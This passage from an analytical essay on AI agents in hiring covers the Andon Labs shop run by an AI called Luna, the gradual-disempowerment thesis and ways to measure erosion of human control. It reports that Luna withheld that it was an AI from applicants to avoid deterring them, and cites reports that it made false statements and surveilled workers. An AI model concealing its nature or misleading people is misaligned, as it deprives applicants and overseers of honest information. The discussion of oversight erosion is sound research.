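Luna did not always disclose that it was an AI unless applicants asked. It explained that mentioning this in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". Deterring applicants is the cost *A*, which concealment can reduce. But concealment increases *R* where the law requires notice, and applicants who find out later may be angrier than if they had known from the start. Felix Johnson, one of the people Luna hired, had been wary of AI scams and came away "quite impressed, a little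 jarred and very surprised", according to Moneywise.

In August 2026 the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presents the case as an early glimpse of an AI boss. The Next Web reports that the AI, Luna, had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Staff at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had made hiring decisions alone, or nearly alone, but it only advised on the dismissal, and only after people had prompted it. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thought a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

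These cases show that an agent can take a vacancy from advertisement to offer, but they are almost no evidence that using one is profitable. The shop has not made a profit, and Andon Labs never expected one. A handful of hires is too few to show whether an agent chooses well, though one worker is late for three shifts in four, which is a poor early sign. Andon Labs formally employs all the staff and guarantees their pay, so it bears the risks that would worry an ordinary company.

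Incidents of this kind may also keep employers cautious. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports that Luna made false statements about the shop, surveilled its workers and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. According to The Next Web, Luna was trying to hire a painter for the shopfront and had probably picked the wrong country from a menu.

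### Competition or organisational change

Competition could push employers to let AI make hiring decisions even if nobody changes their mind about AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI seizing power. In their account, AI systems come to make better and faster economic decisions, and firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that don't. Hiring is among the decisions they expect firms to pass to AI. Firms also stop training people for work they expect AI to take over, so fewer people remain who could take it back. Eventually, decision-makers who give in to these pressures replace those who resist.

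They also expect AI to spread partly because employing people is heavily regulated while AI is barely regulated. This fits hiring less well, since employers there already face discrimination law, the GDPR and a growing number of specific rules. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they share an assumption that AI will progress without interruption. In hiring, progress may be uneven because employers collect so little evidence on the people they reject.

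Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation. They see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks whose results are easy to check and its abilities on open-ended tasks. Hiring is mostly open-ended, since the result takes months to appear and nobody sees how the other candidates would have done. But they also criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, they would presumably want an employer to ask what stands in the way of a better hiring method, and whether that obstacle is justified.

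The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because human control could erode slowly. They disagree more clearly about whether institutions can steer the process or competition will override them. That depends partly on how much an employer loses by keeping the decision with managers. In the example, a firm with 100 employees and a $5 million payroll that fills 20 vacancies a year loses $10,000 a year, or 0.2% of its payroll. It can sustain that loss for decades. A call centre of the same size that replaces 60 people a year loses 0.6%, although a good choice is probably worth less there because people leave so soon. On these figures, competition alone looks too weak to force most firms to let AI make the final choice. Competition is much stronger at the screening stage, where refusing to use AI means paying people to read thousands of applications.

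Hiring data could help to decide between the accounts, if someone collected it. The most useful figure would be the share of rejections and offers that take effect without a person's decision, measured by asking a random sample of employers the same question every year. If that share rose soon after each improvement in AI, in firms of every size and under different laws, it would support Kulveit and colleagues' account. So would evidence that employers where people still make these decisions grow more slowly than similar employers where they don't. If the share differed mainly between countries with different laws, or rose only after firms had reorganised their recruiting, it would support Kapoor and colleagues' account.

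Recruiters can lose real authority while still signing off on decisions, so researchers would also need to record how many minutes recruiters spend on each application and how often they catch planted errors. If both fell after an employer adopted AI, with no change in who officially decides, that would fit the erosion that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Researchers could also look at what employers do when the software fails. An employer has kept control if it can still switch the software off and go back to recruiters who know how to choose candidates, but one that has stopped training recruiters may have to keep software it no longer trusts.
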